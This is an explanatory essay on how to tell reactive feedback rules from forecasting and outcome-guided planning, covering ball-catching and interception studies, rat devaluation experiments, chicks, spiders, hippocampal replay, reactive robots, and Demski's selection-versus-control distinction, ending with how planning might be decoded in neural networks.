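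Suppose a ball is in the air for four seconds and travels towards the fielder at 15 metres per second, with no air resistance. The table shows the tangent of the ball's elevation angle as seen by three people standing still.

| Where the person stands | After 1 s | After 2 s | After 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the landing place | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| 10 m too far back | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| 10 m too far forward | 0.42 | 0.98 | 2.94 |

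Only the first person sees a steady increase. The other two could tell which way to run within two seconds.

A rival theory is that the fielder predicts the landing place and runs there. In the 1990s, the psychologists Peter McLeod and Zoltan Dienes found that fielders tend to be still running when they catch the ball, rather than waiting at the landing place. We would expect this if they were cancelling acceleration, but a fielder who knew the landing place might also choose not to hurry.

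Philip Fink, Patrick Foo and William Warren ran a more direct test in 2009. Players in virtual reality ran to catch balls, and the researchers, like those who studied trout, changed the target's motion partway through. They altered the ball's vertical motion in mid-flight so that a prediction based on its normal path would be wrong. The players' movements agreed with optical acceleration cancellation, but not with prediction of the landing place or with another feedback rule, in which the fielder keeps the ball's image moving along a straight line.

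In *Catching heuristics are optimal control policies* (2016), Boris Belousov, Gerhard Neumann and colleagues questioned whether rules and predictions are competing explanations of catching. They built a mathematical model of a ball and a runner who sees it late and imprecisely, with the movements of both partly unpredictable. They then used the model to calculate the runner's best actions.

When the simulated catcher had enough time to keep watching the ball, its best behaviour matched the four main rules researchers had proposed, including optical acceleration cancellation. Under other conditions, it behaved more as if it were running to a predicted place. The balance between the two depended partly on how long the reaction time was relative to the whole task, and partly on how unpredictable the movements were relative to the errors in seeing them.

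Good, prompt observations reduce the need for prediction. When a ball is in the air for a long time and the fielder can see it clearly, the fielder can use each new look to correct earlier mistakes. A fielder who has to turn away and sprint gets no new observations while running, and so must rely on what they already expect.

The result also limits what we can learn when a catcher's movements match a feedback rule, because a catcher who plans with an accurate model of the ball may move just like one who only cancels acceleration. Belousov and colleagues used a model to derive the best behaviour, but a fielder does not necessarily need one, since practice could produce a rule that works nearly as well.

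### When people lose sight of the target

In *Intercepting a moving target*, Zhao and Warren (2017) tested whether people use an internal model of a target's motion while walking. Ten volunteers in virtual reality walked to meet a green post that moved sideways at 0.6, 0.8 or 1 metre per second. After 2.5 seconds the post passed behind an invisible screen, where it stayed clear, blurred to one of four degrees, or disappeared. The volunteers had to meet it as if they could still see it, which took about four more seconds of walking.

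The experiment could distinguish several possibilities. If people had an accurate model that lasted several seconds, they should do well however blurred the post became. If their model was rougher, their errors should grow with blur but then level off. If vision continually updated the model, heavy blur should make it less accurate, but people should do better when the post disappeared completely, because they could fall back on the model they had formed while the post was clear. If people relied on current vision alone, their errors should be largest when the post disappeared.

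The results matched the last prediction. With the two faster posts, people fell further behind as the blur increased, and their errors jumped when the post disappeared. They ended up as much as a metre behind on average. As long as they could see even a faint blur, they turned more for faster posts. Once the post disappeared, they no longer adjusted their direction to its speed and continued in nearly a straight line.

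People reached the slowest post accurately even when it was hidden. They had nearly finished turning onto the right course before it disappeared, so they could keep walking. A pursuer using proportional navigation could do the same if it lost its signal late in the chase. Reaching a hidden target therefore does not by itself show that someone is keeping track of it.

Zhao and Warren explain how people intercept a target on foot with a feedback rule in which the person turns to stop the target's bearing from changing. The rule is somewhat more complicated than proportional navigation because the change in bearing affects how quickly the person's turning speeds up or slows down, and this effect increases with the target's distance. The rule also includes damping to stop the person from swinging from side to side. It requires an estimate of the target's distance, but not of where the target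 will be.

Zhao and Warren's results are good evidence against a model that guides walking for several seconds without vision, but they do not exclude a brief forecast. The post was hidden for about four seconds, at least sixteen times the human sensorimotor delay, whereas the trout seem to forecast across only one delay. Zhao and Warren accept that a model would fit their results if vision constantly updated it and it faded quickly without vision, but they prefer the feedback rule because it is simpler.

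In a driving experiment by Guy Wallis and colleagues, people changed lanes in a simulator. They did this well when they could see the road. When the road went dark partway through, they failed to turn the wheel back to straighten the car in the new lane, and they kept making this mistake even when the experimenters showed them the result after each attempt. The drivers did not have to reach a moving target, so the difficulty was not only in predicting another object's motion.

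Other experiments have found that people can learn to anticipate a regular change. In a 2009 study by Gabriel Diaz, Flip Phillips and Brett Fajen, participants used a pedal to control their speed as they tried to intercept a ball on a screen. The ball usually sped up part-way through. Participants learned to speed up before the ball did, which they would not have done if they had followed a rule based only on its current bearing. A model that predicted half a second to one second ahead fitted their behaviour best.

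Zhao and Warren doubt that these participants had an accurate model of the ball, since they missed on nearly half the trials. The participants might simply have learned to go faster at a certain point. Zhao (2015), in *Locomotor Interception of a Moving Target*, found something similar in walkers, who learned to turn before the target changed speed. But if the target was hidden after the change, they turned by the same angle each time instead of adapting to the change.

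A learned adjustment like this could be reactive, even though the person acts before the target changes speed. Practice has built the regularity into a rule, and a present cue is enough to trigger the movement. To test whether people forecast the new speed, we could teach them about several cues separately and then combine the cues in a new way. Someone with a useful model of the target should adjust to the combination, while someone who has learned a separate response to each cue might not.

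### Turning before the opponent

A human opponent changes course and tries to be unpredictable. In *Flexible prediction of opponent motion with internal representation in interception behavior* (Tsutsui, Fujii and colleagues, 2021), twelve men played a chasing game in pairs. One player used a joystick to move a red disc past his opponent to a line at the end of an on-screen pitch. The other tried to catch it with a blue disc. Both discs had the same top speed, and the pitch was 7.5, 15 or 30 cm wide.

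The researchers timed how soon the pursuer changed direction after the attacker did. Based on a separate test of reaction times, they counted any response in less than 150 milliseconds as too quick for an ordinary reaction. Pursuers sometimes turned that quickly, and sometimes turned before the attacker did or when he did not turn at all.

Straight-line extrapolation cannot explain why a player would correctly turn before an opponent does, because until the opponent turns, it predicts that he will keep going straight. Tsutsui and colleagues therefore think that players use an internal model, learned from experience, of what opponents tend to do in each situation. To check that there were such tendencies to learn, they trained neural networks to predict an attacker's next position from the positions and speeds of both players. They tested each network on a person whose games were not in its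 training data.

A pursuer might also do this by reacting to the attacker's current position. An attacker near the edge of the pitch has to turn back or lose, so the pursuer could learn to reverse whenever the attacker gets close to the edge, without representing the attacker's future position. Turning too early could therefore come from either a mistaken forecast or a rule that the edge triggers too soon.

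Some early turns would happen by accident too. A pursuer who turned at random, once a second on average, would turn in about 14 per cent of 150-millisecond periods. Early turns are good evidence of anticipation only if they happen more often than they would by chance. They are good evidence of a forecast if they also change appropriately when the player meets a new combination of position, speed and space.

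### Whether being ahead is evidence of forecasting

Researchers can look for forecasting by measuring how far ahead of the target a pursuer is aiming. They can extend the pursuer's current heading until it crosses the target's path, then calculate how long the target will take to reach that point. If it will take half a second, the pursuer is in some sense half a second ahead.

A pursuer using proportional navigation can score high on this measure without forecasting anything. At the start of the worked chase, it heads straight for the target's present position. One second later, it is heading for a place the target will reach about 1.5 seconds after that. By three seconds, it is aiming more than two seconds ahead. The pursuer uses the same feedback rule throughout, though an observer might conclude that it had learned to predict the target's path.

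A change in this lead can also have more than one explanation. When Márquez, Lemus and Treviño froze the cursor for the last part of each trial, their participants moved towards the landing place earlier. They might have forecast more, or they might have responded more strongly to the same visual information. In the worked chase, the pursuer's lead after one second is 10 degrees if N is 3 and 17 degrees if N is 5. Someone who learned to use a higher gain when late corrections were impossible would therefore get ahead sooner without forecasting further ahead.

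Late corrections are not decisive either. Márquez and Treviño point out that a person relying purely on prediction should make few adjustments near the end, because the plan would already be complete. Late adjustments therefore show that a person is using some feedback, but the trout results suggest that an animal can forecast and correct its course at the same time.

A measured lead is much more useful if researchers can compare it with the lead each feedback rule would produce in the same trial. To do this, they simulate each rule with a realistic delay and gain, then look for a lead it cannot explain. A smoothly moving target is a poor choice for this test because its present motion already indicates where it is going.

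Before a ball bounces, its direction of motion does not reveal how high it will rise, because that also depends on how elastic it is. Mary Hayhoe, Gabriel Diaz and colleagues have studied people who look ahead to where a ball will be after it bounces. According to Zhao and Warren, Hayhoe's group proposed that an internal model of the ball's elasticity guides these eye movements. A rule for following the ball's image cannot explain why the eyes move to a place where there is nothing yet to see.

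## Whether an animal acts for the sake of an outcome

A cat might predict a mouse's path and still chase the mouse by a fixed rule, regardless of what happens when it catches the mouse. Films of chases rarely show whether an animal is acting for the sake of the outcome, because experimenters do not usually change how much the animal wants its prey or what running towards it achieves. Psychologists who study learning have changed both, mostly with rats that press levers for food.

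### Belief and desire

In 1990 the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed a test for whether an animal's action depends on a belief that the action causes access to some outcome and a desire for that outcome. The action must also be rational given that belief and desire. In *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, Heyes and Dickinson (1995) defend these criteria as practical guides for experimenters and accept that no single experiment is decisive.

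Each criterion can be tested by experiment. If a rat presses a lever for the sake of food, it should stop once it has learned that pressing no longer produces the food, or that the food is no longer worth having. The person walking to a café faced the same two changes when the coffee machine broke and when they had had enough coffee after three cups. An animal that adjusts to both changes is probably making an outcome-guided choice.

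The rat does not need to put its belief into words. *Instrumental Actions*, a set of lecture notes on philosophy and psychology, equates the belief with a representation of what the action causes, and the desire with a representation of the outcome's current value. The first is P and the second is V in the formula that compared the train with the bus.

### Habits and stored values

In a habit, a situation triggers a response because past rewards strengthened the connection between the two. The American psychologist Edward Thorndike described this strengthening in his law of effect. *Instrumental Actions* gives the example of an empty glass that triggers pouring. The strength of the connection depends on what was rewarding in the past, so the glass triggers pouring whether or not anyone wants a drink now.

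According to the same notes, habitual actions are still directed at outcomes, because habits exist to bring about the results that once rewarded them. If so, a habit is another case of having a goal without representing it. It resembles a homing missile's steering, except that the animal's own history of rewards set up the connection between stimulus and response.

In 2005 Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan described the contrast between the two kinds of control in computational terms. Dayan and Berridge (2014) explain the distinction in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*. A model-based method stores what each action leads to, searches through possible futures and works out how good each would be. A model-free method stores only a running estimate of how well each action has turned out, with no information about what the reward was, and chooses the action with the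 highest estimate.

Suppose a rat has two levers. The left lever brings a food pellet worth 5, and the right brings a sip of sugar water worth 4. A model-free system keeps a number Q for each lever, and after each press it moves that number a tenth of the way towards the reward r that it has just received:

Q ← Q + 0.1(r − Q).

After long training, Q is about 5 for the left lever and 4 for the right. A model-based system instead stores that the left lever brings pellets and the right brings sugar water, and it looks up the current value of each outcome. Suppose the rat then eats some pellets in another cage and falls ill, so a pellet is now worth −5.

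| | Left lever | Right lever | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored values before the illness | 5 | 4 | Left |
| Search of the model before the illness | Pellet, worth 5 | Sugar water, worth 4 | Left |
| Stored values after the illness | 5 | 4 | Left |
| Search of the model after the illness | Pellet, worth −5 | Sugar water, worth 4 | Right |

The stored values have not changed, because the rat has not pressed a lever since it fell ill. The model-based rat has not pressed one either, but it can combine what it knows about the lever with what it has since learned about pellets.

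Searching a model can take a lot of computation. With four possible actions at each of ten steps, there are more than a million sequences to consider. Stored values can be used immediately, but they take a lot of experience to become accurate. Daw and colleagues suggested that the brain has both methods and relies on whichever gives less uncertain estimates. This would usually be the model early in training and the stored values after long practice.

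### Making a food worthless

Christopher Adams and Dickinson tested the rat's side of this example in a 1981 experiment. Their rats pressed a lever for one kind of food and received another kind free. The experimenters then made the rats dislike one of the foods by following it with an injection of lithium chloride, which causes nausea. The rats could then press the lever again, but it no longer delivered food. Rats that disliked the food they had earned pressed less than rats that disliked the free food. Both groups had been ill and had come to dislike a food, so the difference must have depended on whether the lever had delivered that food.

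The test must take place without food because otherwise a model-free rat would change its behaviour too. In the two-lever example, its estimate for the left lever would fall from 5 to 4 after one nauseating pellet and to 3.1 after two. It would then prefer the right lever, and an observer could not tell it from a rat with a model. Balleine and Dezfouli (2019) note in *Hierarchical Action Control* that even very well-practised actions adjust quickly when they produce the unwanted food.

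Many later experiments use two actions and two foods. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes a version in which a rat learns to press a lever for pellets and pull a chain for sugar solution, then eats as much of one food as it wants. If the rat then cuts back only on the action that earned that food, general fullness cannot be the reason. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (2026) reports a similar test with one lever and two flavours of a liquid food. Mice with limited training pressed less after 45 minutes with the flavour they had earned than after 45 minutes with the other.

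Practice can make animals insensitive to a change in the food's value. In 1982 Adams found that rats pressed a lever less after the food was devalued if they had made 100 rewarded presses, but not if they had made 500. Brain studies suggest that a separate process takes over with practice. Balleine reports in *Corticostriatal Intrusions* that rats with damage to one part of the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, respond as if neither the food's value nor its connection with the action had changed. When researchers switch off a neighbouring part, even rats with long training adjust to both changes.

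A rat that acts for the sake of an outcome may still fail the test. Heyes and Dickinson point out that rats trained while hungry to earn sugar solution change their behaviour when thirsty only if they have previously tasted the solution while thirsty. A researcher who left out this tasting might conclude that the rats were not acting for an outcome, when in fact they had not learned what the solution was worth to them when thirsty.

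An experiment by Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge shows that passing the test is not enough by itself to establish that an animal acts for the sake of an outcome either. A lever appeared through the wall of a cage just before a squirt of water three times as salty as the sea entered a rat's mouth. The rats learned to avoid the lever. Then the experimenters injected them with drugs that produce a craving for salt, which these rats had never felt before. When the lever next appeared, without any salt water, the rats approached it eagerly and nibbled it.

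The rats' behaviour changed with the current value of salt before they had tasted it in their new state, which Dayan and Berridge take as evidence of a model. But the lever was not salty, and pressing it had never produced salt. The rats may have represented salt without believing that nibbling the lever would bring it. Heyes and Dickinson therefore also require evidence of a belief about the action.

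### Breaking the link between action and outcome

Researchers test whether an animal believes its action produces an outcome by making the action useless while keeping the outcome equally attractive. Suppose a rat has a 5 per cent chance of getting a pellet in each second that it presses a lever, and no chance in a second without a press. If it presses every second, it gets about three pellets a minute. The experimenter then makes pellets just as likely in the seconds without a press. Pressing is still followed by food as often as before, but the rat would get as many pellets without pressing.

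Psychologists call this contingency degradation. Rats and people usually respond less when it happens, and Balleine adds that free deliveries of one food reduce only the action that earned that food. A simple habit should persist, since reward still follows the response. However, because rewards keep arriving during this test, a model-free system that also stored a value for doing nothing could gradually learn that pressing gained it nothing. A devaluation test without reward prevents this learning, so the two tests together provide stronger evidence than either alone.

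An experimenter can go further and make the action prevent the outcome. Heyes and Dickinson describe a pigeon that had learned that a small light signalled food, and pecked at it. The experimenters then withheld the food whenever the pigeon pecked. Eventually the light no longer signalled food and the pigeon stopped pecking, so the food came back. The light became a signal for food again, and the pigeon went back to pecking, which it would have had no reason to do if it had understood that pecking prevented the food. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials.

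### Chicks in a looking-glass world

In *Through the Looking-Glass*, Alice can reach things only by walking away from them. Hershberger (1986) gave chicks the same problem in *An approach through the looking-glass*. Forty hungry chicks, a few days old, had learned to eat from a cup in a long, narrow alley. A machine then tracked each chick and moved the cup in the same direction. For half of the chicks, the cup moved twice as far as they did.

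Let g₀ be the starting distance between chick and cup, and x the distance the chick runs towards the cup. The gap is then

g = g₀ − x + 2x = g₀ + x.

A chick that starts 20 cm from the cup and runs 20 cm towards it ends up 40 cm from it. If the chick runs 20 cm in the opposite direction, the cup reaches it and it can eat. For the other 20 chicks, the cup moved half as far as they did, so running a distance x towards it reduced the starting gap g₀ to g₀ − x/2. They could reach the cup by running towards it, but had to run twice as far as usual.

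In some groups the cup moved alone, and in others the chick's whole visible surroundings moved with it. Each chick had ten trials a day for ten days, with a minute per trial to reach the food.

| What moved | Success when it moved half as far as the chick | Success when it moved twice as far |
|---|---|---|
| The cup and the surroundings | 94% | 22% |
| The cup alone | 99% | 35% |

Half of the chicks in fully reversed surroundings never succeeded four times in a row, even from 7.6 cm away. The more active ones repeatedly chased the food cup to the far end of the alley. When Hershberger kept everything still at the end of the experiment, all four groups succeeded on at least 96 per cent of trials, so the unsuccessful chicks were able and willing to reach food.

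This test reverses the sign of the feedback, which distinguishes a system that only homes from one that selects actions by their outcomes. Suppose an animal runs towards food at a speed proportional to the gap g, so that dx/dt = kg. In an ordinary alley, dg/dt = −kg and the gap closes, but in the looking-glass alley, dg/dt = kg and the gap grows. A homing rule has a fixed direction of correction, so the animal keeps running towards the food, and runs faster as the gap grows. An animal that chose its direction by the outcome could run away from the food to reach it, once it had learned how the alley worked.

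One chick did well in fully reversed surroundings, failing on only 6 of its last 60 trials. It stopped looking at the cup and instead sidestepped along the alley with its head up until a piece of shiny tape above the cup was straight in front of it, then lowered its head to eat. If it had stopped in the wrong place, it saw the cup and chased it away as the other chicks did, but it soon went back to sidestepping.

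Reaching the food in this experiment would not prove that a chick chose its action for the outcome, because with enough rewards a model-free learner could acquire a habit of running away from cups. The failures are more informative, but only about approaching food. The same chicks might have passed a test that used a less natural action, such as pressing a key.

Hershberger did not think the chicks lacked intentions. He ran the experiment to test Powers's theory that animals control what they perceive. On this theory, a chick intends to see the cup loom larger, and a feedback loop automatically moves its legs to bring that about. The chick would then have something like a reference signal for its goal but no belief about which way of running achieves it, and such a signal is not enough for outcome-guided choice.

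### Whether the criteria are too strict

The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff objected to how Heyes and Dickinson interpreted such failures. Chicks that approached the cup still reached food on about 30 per cent of trials, which might be enough to sustain a belief that approaching works. Hershberger's account gives this some support, since a chick sometimes snatched a beakful as the cup moved away.

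Heyes and Dickinson replied that the pigeon stopped pecking, and that the food it got by not pecking then made it start again, so occasional success did not explain why the pecking continued. Some of Hershberger's chicks behaved similarly. When the cup moved alone, they at first learned to walk to the tape that marked the right place, then turn and eat. With practice, they began to turn too early, saw the cup and chased it, and succeeded less often. This fits the view that seeing food triggers approach, regardless of what the approach achieves.

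Allen and Bekoff also argued that a belief or desire might affect behaviour without leading to a rational action. For example, a predator may have a mental image of the prey it is searching for, or a bee may have a map of its surroundings. Heyes and Dickinson asked how anyone could tell that such a state was about something for the animal unless it controlled behaviour that made sense given its content. Natural selection makes many simple reactions look sensible in an animal's usual surroundings, so they thought researchers should study behaviour in unusual surroundings.

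In a separate essay, *Intentionality*, Allen (1995) argues that scientists should not fix a definition of mental representation before comparing species. Chemists, for example, sorted samples of gold by colour, density and hardness before they had a theory of atoms. Defining gold by those properties would have prejudged what it was.

The philosopher Peter Carruthers counts much simpler states as beliefs and desires than Heyes and Dickinson do. A bee that has learned where flowers are can use that information to fly to them, to fly home from them, or to direct other bees to them in a dance. He takes this as evidence that one state carries the information and a separate state determines what the bee does with it. The desert ant's home vector is similar, since the ant has it before using it to go home.

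These cases are a good reason not to use the belief and desire criteria as a general test for representation. The ant's vector would still represent the nest even if the ant kept running home after the nest had lost all its value. But the evidence the criteria require is the right evidence for the narrower question of whether an animal makes outcome-guided choices.

### Whether there are only two kinds of control

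When an animal fails the tests for acting for the sake of an outcome, researchers often treat its action as a habit. Balleine and Dezfouli think this is a mistake, because the animal could also fail through confusion or forgetting, or because it cannot connect what it believes with what it wants. In those cases it would be trying to act for an outcome but failing, and habit need not be involved. Calling an action a habit should require positive evidence, such as a response that starts faster than deliberation would allow.

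One action can also involve both kinds of control. In an experiment that Balleine and Dezfouli describe, rats earned one food with one action and then always earned a second food with a second action. The experimenters stopped rewarding both actions until the rats gave up, and then delivered the first food free. The rats responded with the second action, which used to follow that food. If they had thought of the food as a goal, they should have repeated the first action, which had earned it.

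The food still served as a cue when the rats no longer wanted it. But in a related experiment, the rats performed the cued action less vigorously when the food it would earn had been devalued. A cue may therefore bring an action to mind before the animal evaluates its outcome. Balleine and Dezfouli also suggest that animals can choose a whole sequence of movements for its outcome and then perform each one automatically. For example, someone may drive to work because of a meeting but change gear out of habit.

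Alternatively, habits may respond to value through whatever controls them. *Motivational control of habits* (Eder, Mitschke and colleagues, 2025) describes a continuing debate about whether insensitivity to reward is part of the definition of a habit or depends on how much effort the brain puts into restraining the habit.

A computer program can also mix the two methods in a single decision. A chess program may search several moves ahead and then use a stored estimate of how good the resulting position is. Its choice is outcome-guided over those few moves and relies on past experience beyond them. The two methods are therefore the ends of a range.

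### Habits are hard to produce in people

If practice turns outcome-guided actions into habits, people who practise more should adjust less well when an outcome loses its value. In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues found that people trained for three days to press keys for a snack kept pressing after eating their fill of it, while people trained for one day slowed down. Three later studies did not find this difference.

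In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) suspected that some participants still wanted the snack, perhaps to eat later, which would make pressing for it rational. They replaced the snacks with money and devalued one outcome by making it cost money. Their 107 participants trained for either one day or three. Both groups pressed much less for the devalued outcome, and the extra training did not make people more habitual. The researchers classed 77 per cent of the three-day group as sensitive to the change, compared with 56 per cent of the one-day group.

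People who kept pressing also tended not to know which outcome had lost its value. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues reanalysed data from two of the failed replications and again found more habit-like pressing where the devaluation had worked less well.

People may have habits but override them when they have time to think. Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does time pressure reveal habits?* Participants had 1,440 practice trials over six days to learn whether to telephone each of four imaginary organisations or cycle to it. In the final test, they had between 0.2 and 1.4 seconds to prepare each response.

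One group now had to give the opposite response to two of the organisations. With the least time to respond, they were right on 64 per cent of the trials where the correct response had changed and 89 per cent of those where it had not. With more time, they made the old responses much less often. The other group had to stop responding to organisations whose outcome had lost its value. They held back on about 83 per cent of those trials even with the least time, and more time did not help.

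Time pressure therefore exposed a strong habit when people had to swap one response for another, but not when they had to act on an outcome's new value. Forgetting may explain some of the second group's errors, since people's knowledge of which organisation led to which outcome had fallen from 93 to 79 per cent over the week. In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) report that the other standard test, which breaks the link between action and reward, did not reveal habits in people either.

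These results mostly weaken the inference that a person or rat that fails the test is acting out of habit. If it stops working for an outcome that has become worthless, without having received that outcome again, this is still good evidence that a representation of the outcome was guiding the action.

### Spiders that take detours

Another approach is to look at what animals do about a goal they cannot currently sense. An animal that only homes in on its goal would get stuck behind a wall, so going round the wall suggests planning, though the animal may also succeed by accident. Regolin, Vallortigara and Zanforlin (1995) note that a chick moving at random behind a barrier might reach the end and then hear or smell the other chicks on the far side. They thought it more informative to watch what a chick does while the goal is out of sight and no such cues can guide it.

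*Portia* is a genus of small jumping spiders that hunt other spiders. In 1997 Michael Tarsitano and Robert Jackson placed *Portia* on a platform from which it could see a dead spider and two routes, only one of which led to the prey. Once it left the platform, it could no longer see the prey. In 12 arrangements, the spiders chose the correct route more often than the wrong one, even when they had to begin by walking directly away from the prey or pass the start of the wrong route.

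A simple scanning rule might explain much of this. In 1999 Tarsitano and Richard Andrew studied how the spiders scan the routes before setting off. The spiders looked along the horizontal parts of a route, and tended to turn their gaze back when they reached a gap. This would leave them looking mostly at the route without gaps. A spider that walked towards whatever it had looked at most would usually go the right way, without comparing where the two routes ended.

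In 2016, Fiona Cross and Jackson gave a harder task to spiders from 15 spider-eating species, including *Portia*. They put each spider on top of a tower surrounded by water, which these spiders avoid. The spider could see one box with prey and one without. To reach the prey, it had to climb down and take the correct one of two indirect walkways, sometimes after passing the wrong one. The spider could not see the prey during the walk, but all 15 species chose correctly more often than not.

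The spiders must have remembered something after they came down from the tower. It could have been a representation of the prey, or only the appearance or direction of the walkway they had picked out. A 2017 experiment suggests that *Portia* remembers something about the prey at the end of the route. Cross and Jackson changed the number of prey while the spiders were on their detour and could not see them. When the scene came back into view, spiders that found a different number, such as two instead of one, often behaved differently from spiders that found the same number as before.

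This is good evidence that *Portia* represents an absent target, and some evidence that it selects a route in advance. It does not show that the spider chooses a route because of the prey's current value. To test that, an experimenter could put a different kind of prey at the end of each route, let the spider study both, and then make it lose interest in one kind before it sets off. A spider that acts for the sake of the outcome should then take the route to the other kind without looking again.

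### Brain activity that runs ahead

In rats, researchers can look for represented outcomes in the brain itself. The hippocampus, a structure important for memory, contains place cells, each most active when the rat is in a particular spot. If cells for places along a path fire in quick succession while the rat is standing still, researchers can work out which path the firing represents.

In 2013, Brad Pfeiffer and David Foster recorded as many as 250 place cells at once in rats exploring a two-metre-square arena with 36 small wells. One well, the day's "home", held liquid chocolate on every other trial. On the trials in between, the rats had to search for chocolate in one of the other wells, so they returned home from different starting points. Just before a rat set off for home, its place cells often fired in sequences that traced a path from its current position to the home well. The sequences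 matched the path the rat was about to take better than the path it had just taken, even for combinations of start and home that were new to the rat.

The sequences represent places ahead of the rat, and the home well changed from day to day, so a fixed response to the arena cannot explain them. But a sequence that matches the rat's next path may not have caused the rat to take it. The rat might have already chosen the path, or the hippocampus might have been strengthening a memory of a useful place.

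Two later studies give reasons for caution. In 2019 Alyssa Carey, Matthijs van der Meer and colleagues made rats hungry on some days and thirsty on others, and trained them on a maze with food at one end and water at the other. The rats mostly chose the reward they had been deprived of, but their hippocampal sequences tended to run towards the other one. In 2021 Anna Gillespie, Loren Frank and colleagues found that sequences during a maze task did not predict the rat's next choice. The sequences more often represented places where the rat had found reward earlier, or places it had not visited for some time.

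Stronger evidence comes from changing the brain activity. Can Liu, Antonio Fernández-Ruiz and colleagues (2023) used light to disturb the order in which rats' place cells fired on certain paths, while leaving the cells' overall activity much the same. The rats' brains no longer replayed those paths afterwards, and the rats were worse at learning the best new routes, though they could still learn to associate a place with reward. The order of firing therefore matters for learning routes, which takes more than associating a place with reward.

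In another experiment from 2023, Chongxi Lai, Albert Lee and colleagues let rats control a virtual-reality display with their hippocampal activity. The rats learned to move themselves or an object to a goal on the display by producing the activity pattern associated with that place, without walking there. They could evidently call up a representation of a distant place when it was useful.

The most direct test of whether rats use these sequences to decide where to go would be to change the destination of a particular sequence just before a rat chooses, and see whether the choice changes with it. None of these experiments did this. If the experimenter also devalued the food at one destination, a rat that was comparing outcomes should avoid that place even when the sequence led there.

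## Telling reactive machines from planning machines

Researchers can study planning more freely in machines than in rats, whose plans, if they have any, are hard to rewrite. An engineer can build a machine from simple parts and see how much it achieves without a plan, and a researcher can change almost any number inside a trained network and watch what the network does next.

### Carts and robots that only react

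In *Vehicles* (1984), the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg imagined small carts with two light sensors in front and a motor on each rear wheel. In the simplest two-sensor carts, a wire from each sensor speeds up or slows down one motor, and there is nothing else inside. If b is the distance between the wheels, the cart turns left at the rate

(right wheel's speed − left wheel's speed)/b.

Suppose a lamp stands to the left, and each sensor speeds up the wheel on the opposite side. The left sensor receives more light, so the right wheel runs faster and the cart turns towards the lamp. If the wheels are 10 cm apart and run at 6 and 4 cm per second, the cart turns at about 11 degrees per second. Two wires are enough for the light-seeking rule described earlier. Braitenberg named the possible wirings after the behaviour the carts seem to show.

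| Wires | Effect of light on the motor | What the cart does near a lamp | Braitenberg's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncrossed | Speeds it up | Turns away, and slows down once it is in the dark | Fear |
| Crossed | Speeds it up | Turns towards the lamp and hits it at speed | Aggression |
| Uncrossed | Slows it down | Turns towards the lamp and stops in front of it | Love |
| Crossed | Slows it down | Lingers near the lamp, then turns away | Exploration |

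The names no longer describe the behavior in unusual situations. If the lamp is directly ahead of the "fearful" cart, both wheels speed up equally and the cart drives into the lamp.

*Braitenberg Vehicles*, a web page about a simulator of the carts, quotes Braitenberg's "law of uphill analysis and downhill invention", according to which guessing a machine's structure from its behaviour is much harder than building a structure that produces the behaviour. For example, some of the later vehicles in his book contain a part that predicts what will happen next, and an observer might not notice the difference.

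Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, began building real robots on similar lines in the 1980s. Earlier robots such as Shakey, built in California in the late 1960s, were slow because they made a model of the room and planned a route through it before moving. Brooks's robots instead ran several simple behaviours at once, such as avoiding obstacles and wandering, with some able to override others and no central model connecting them.

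One of these robots, Herbert, collected empty drinks cans from desks. One behaviour drove the robot until a can was in front of it, but sent no message to the arm. The arm began to reach when the wheels stopped turning, and the hand closed when something came between its fingers. Herbert could work in a cluttered office where people kept moving things, because it never relied on an outdated model of the room.

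This approach does not suit tasks that depend on things a robot cannot currently sense. Herbert could not have gone back for a can it had seen an hour earlier in another room. Around 1990 Maja Matarić, who worked in Brooks's laboratory, built a robot called Toto that followed walls, stored the landmarks it passed and could return to them. When someone chose a destination, a signal spread from that landmark through the stored network, and Toto used the signal to decide which way to go. Toto had no central planner, but its network of landmarks was a map. Early Roomba vacuum cleaners, made by a company Brooks co-founded, bounced around a room without a map. In 2015 the company added a model that made one, so that it could resume cleaning where it had stopped to recharge.

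### Selection and control

A machine that has a map does not necessarily use it to compare routes. Abram Demski's essay *Selection vs Control* (2019) distinguishes two kinds of optimization. A selector can generate many options, evaluate each one, and output only the best. A controller can take only one path through the world, and each step affects what it can do next.

Demski's standard example of a controller is a heat-seeking missile. For comparison, *Control vs Selection*, a later blog post, describes a hypothetical selector that finds its target with a device that can teleport its user to any point in space and back. The missile cannot visit a place, find no target there, then return to the launcher and try again.

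One way to measure optimization is by how small a target the system hits among all the possibilities. If a program checks 1,024 designs and outputs the best, it has picked out one possibility in 1,024, which is 10 bits of optimization. A guided missile's optimization is harder to measure because the missile takes only one path. An observer has to decide which other paths it might have taken and, if nothing inside it specifies a goal, which outcomes to count as good.

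A chess program is both a selector and a controller. It cannot take back a move in the real game, but it tries out many continuations before each move. With 30 legal moves in each position, looking three moves ahead means examining 27,000 continuations to play one move. Demski points out that the best known way to build a powerful controller is to put this kind of search inside it. The search usually runs on a model of the world, so the model's accuracy limits how good its choices can be.

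A guided missile might instead use a model to track its target and then calculate its course from a formula, without selecting anything. Forecast-guided control, such as the trout's steering, may work this way. A homing device that only turns in response to the line of sight does not even need a model.

Selection can also happen without planning. Natural selection acts on variants in the real world, preserving those that reproduce, without any model of what will happen. It has probably set the gains of many animals' steering rules. For a given animal or machine, we therefore have to ask whether selection happened before it existed or happens inside it as it decides what to do.

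Demski was not satisfied with any precise definition of selection and control. A gambler choosing among slot machines with fixed odds can try any machine at any time, as a selector can, but every pull has real consequences, as a controller's actions do. Demski also considered whether selection and control might be two ways of analysing a system rather than two kinds of system, and remained somewhat confused about this. Even without a perfect definition, researchers can investigate whether a machine's mechanism evaluates options before it acts.

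### Decoding a plan and changing it

Engineers who program a chess engine to search know that it searches, but nobody writes the steps that a trained neural network follows. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the outputs are good, and the result might be a large collection of reactions, a search, or some of each.

Researchers can look for a plan in three steps:

1. They try to decode a future state or move from the network's activations, the numbers it computes while it works.
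2. They alter the activations that seem to represent that future.
3. They check whether the network's behaviour changes to match the altered content.

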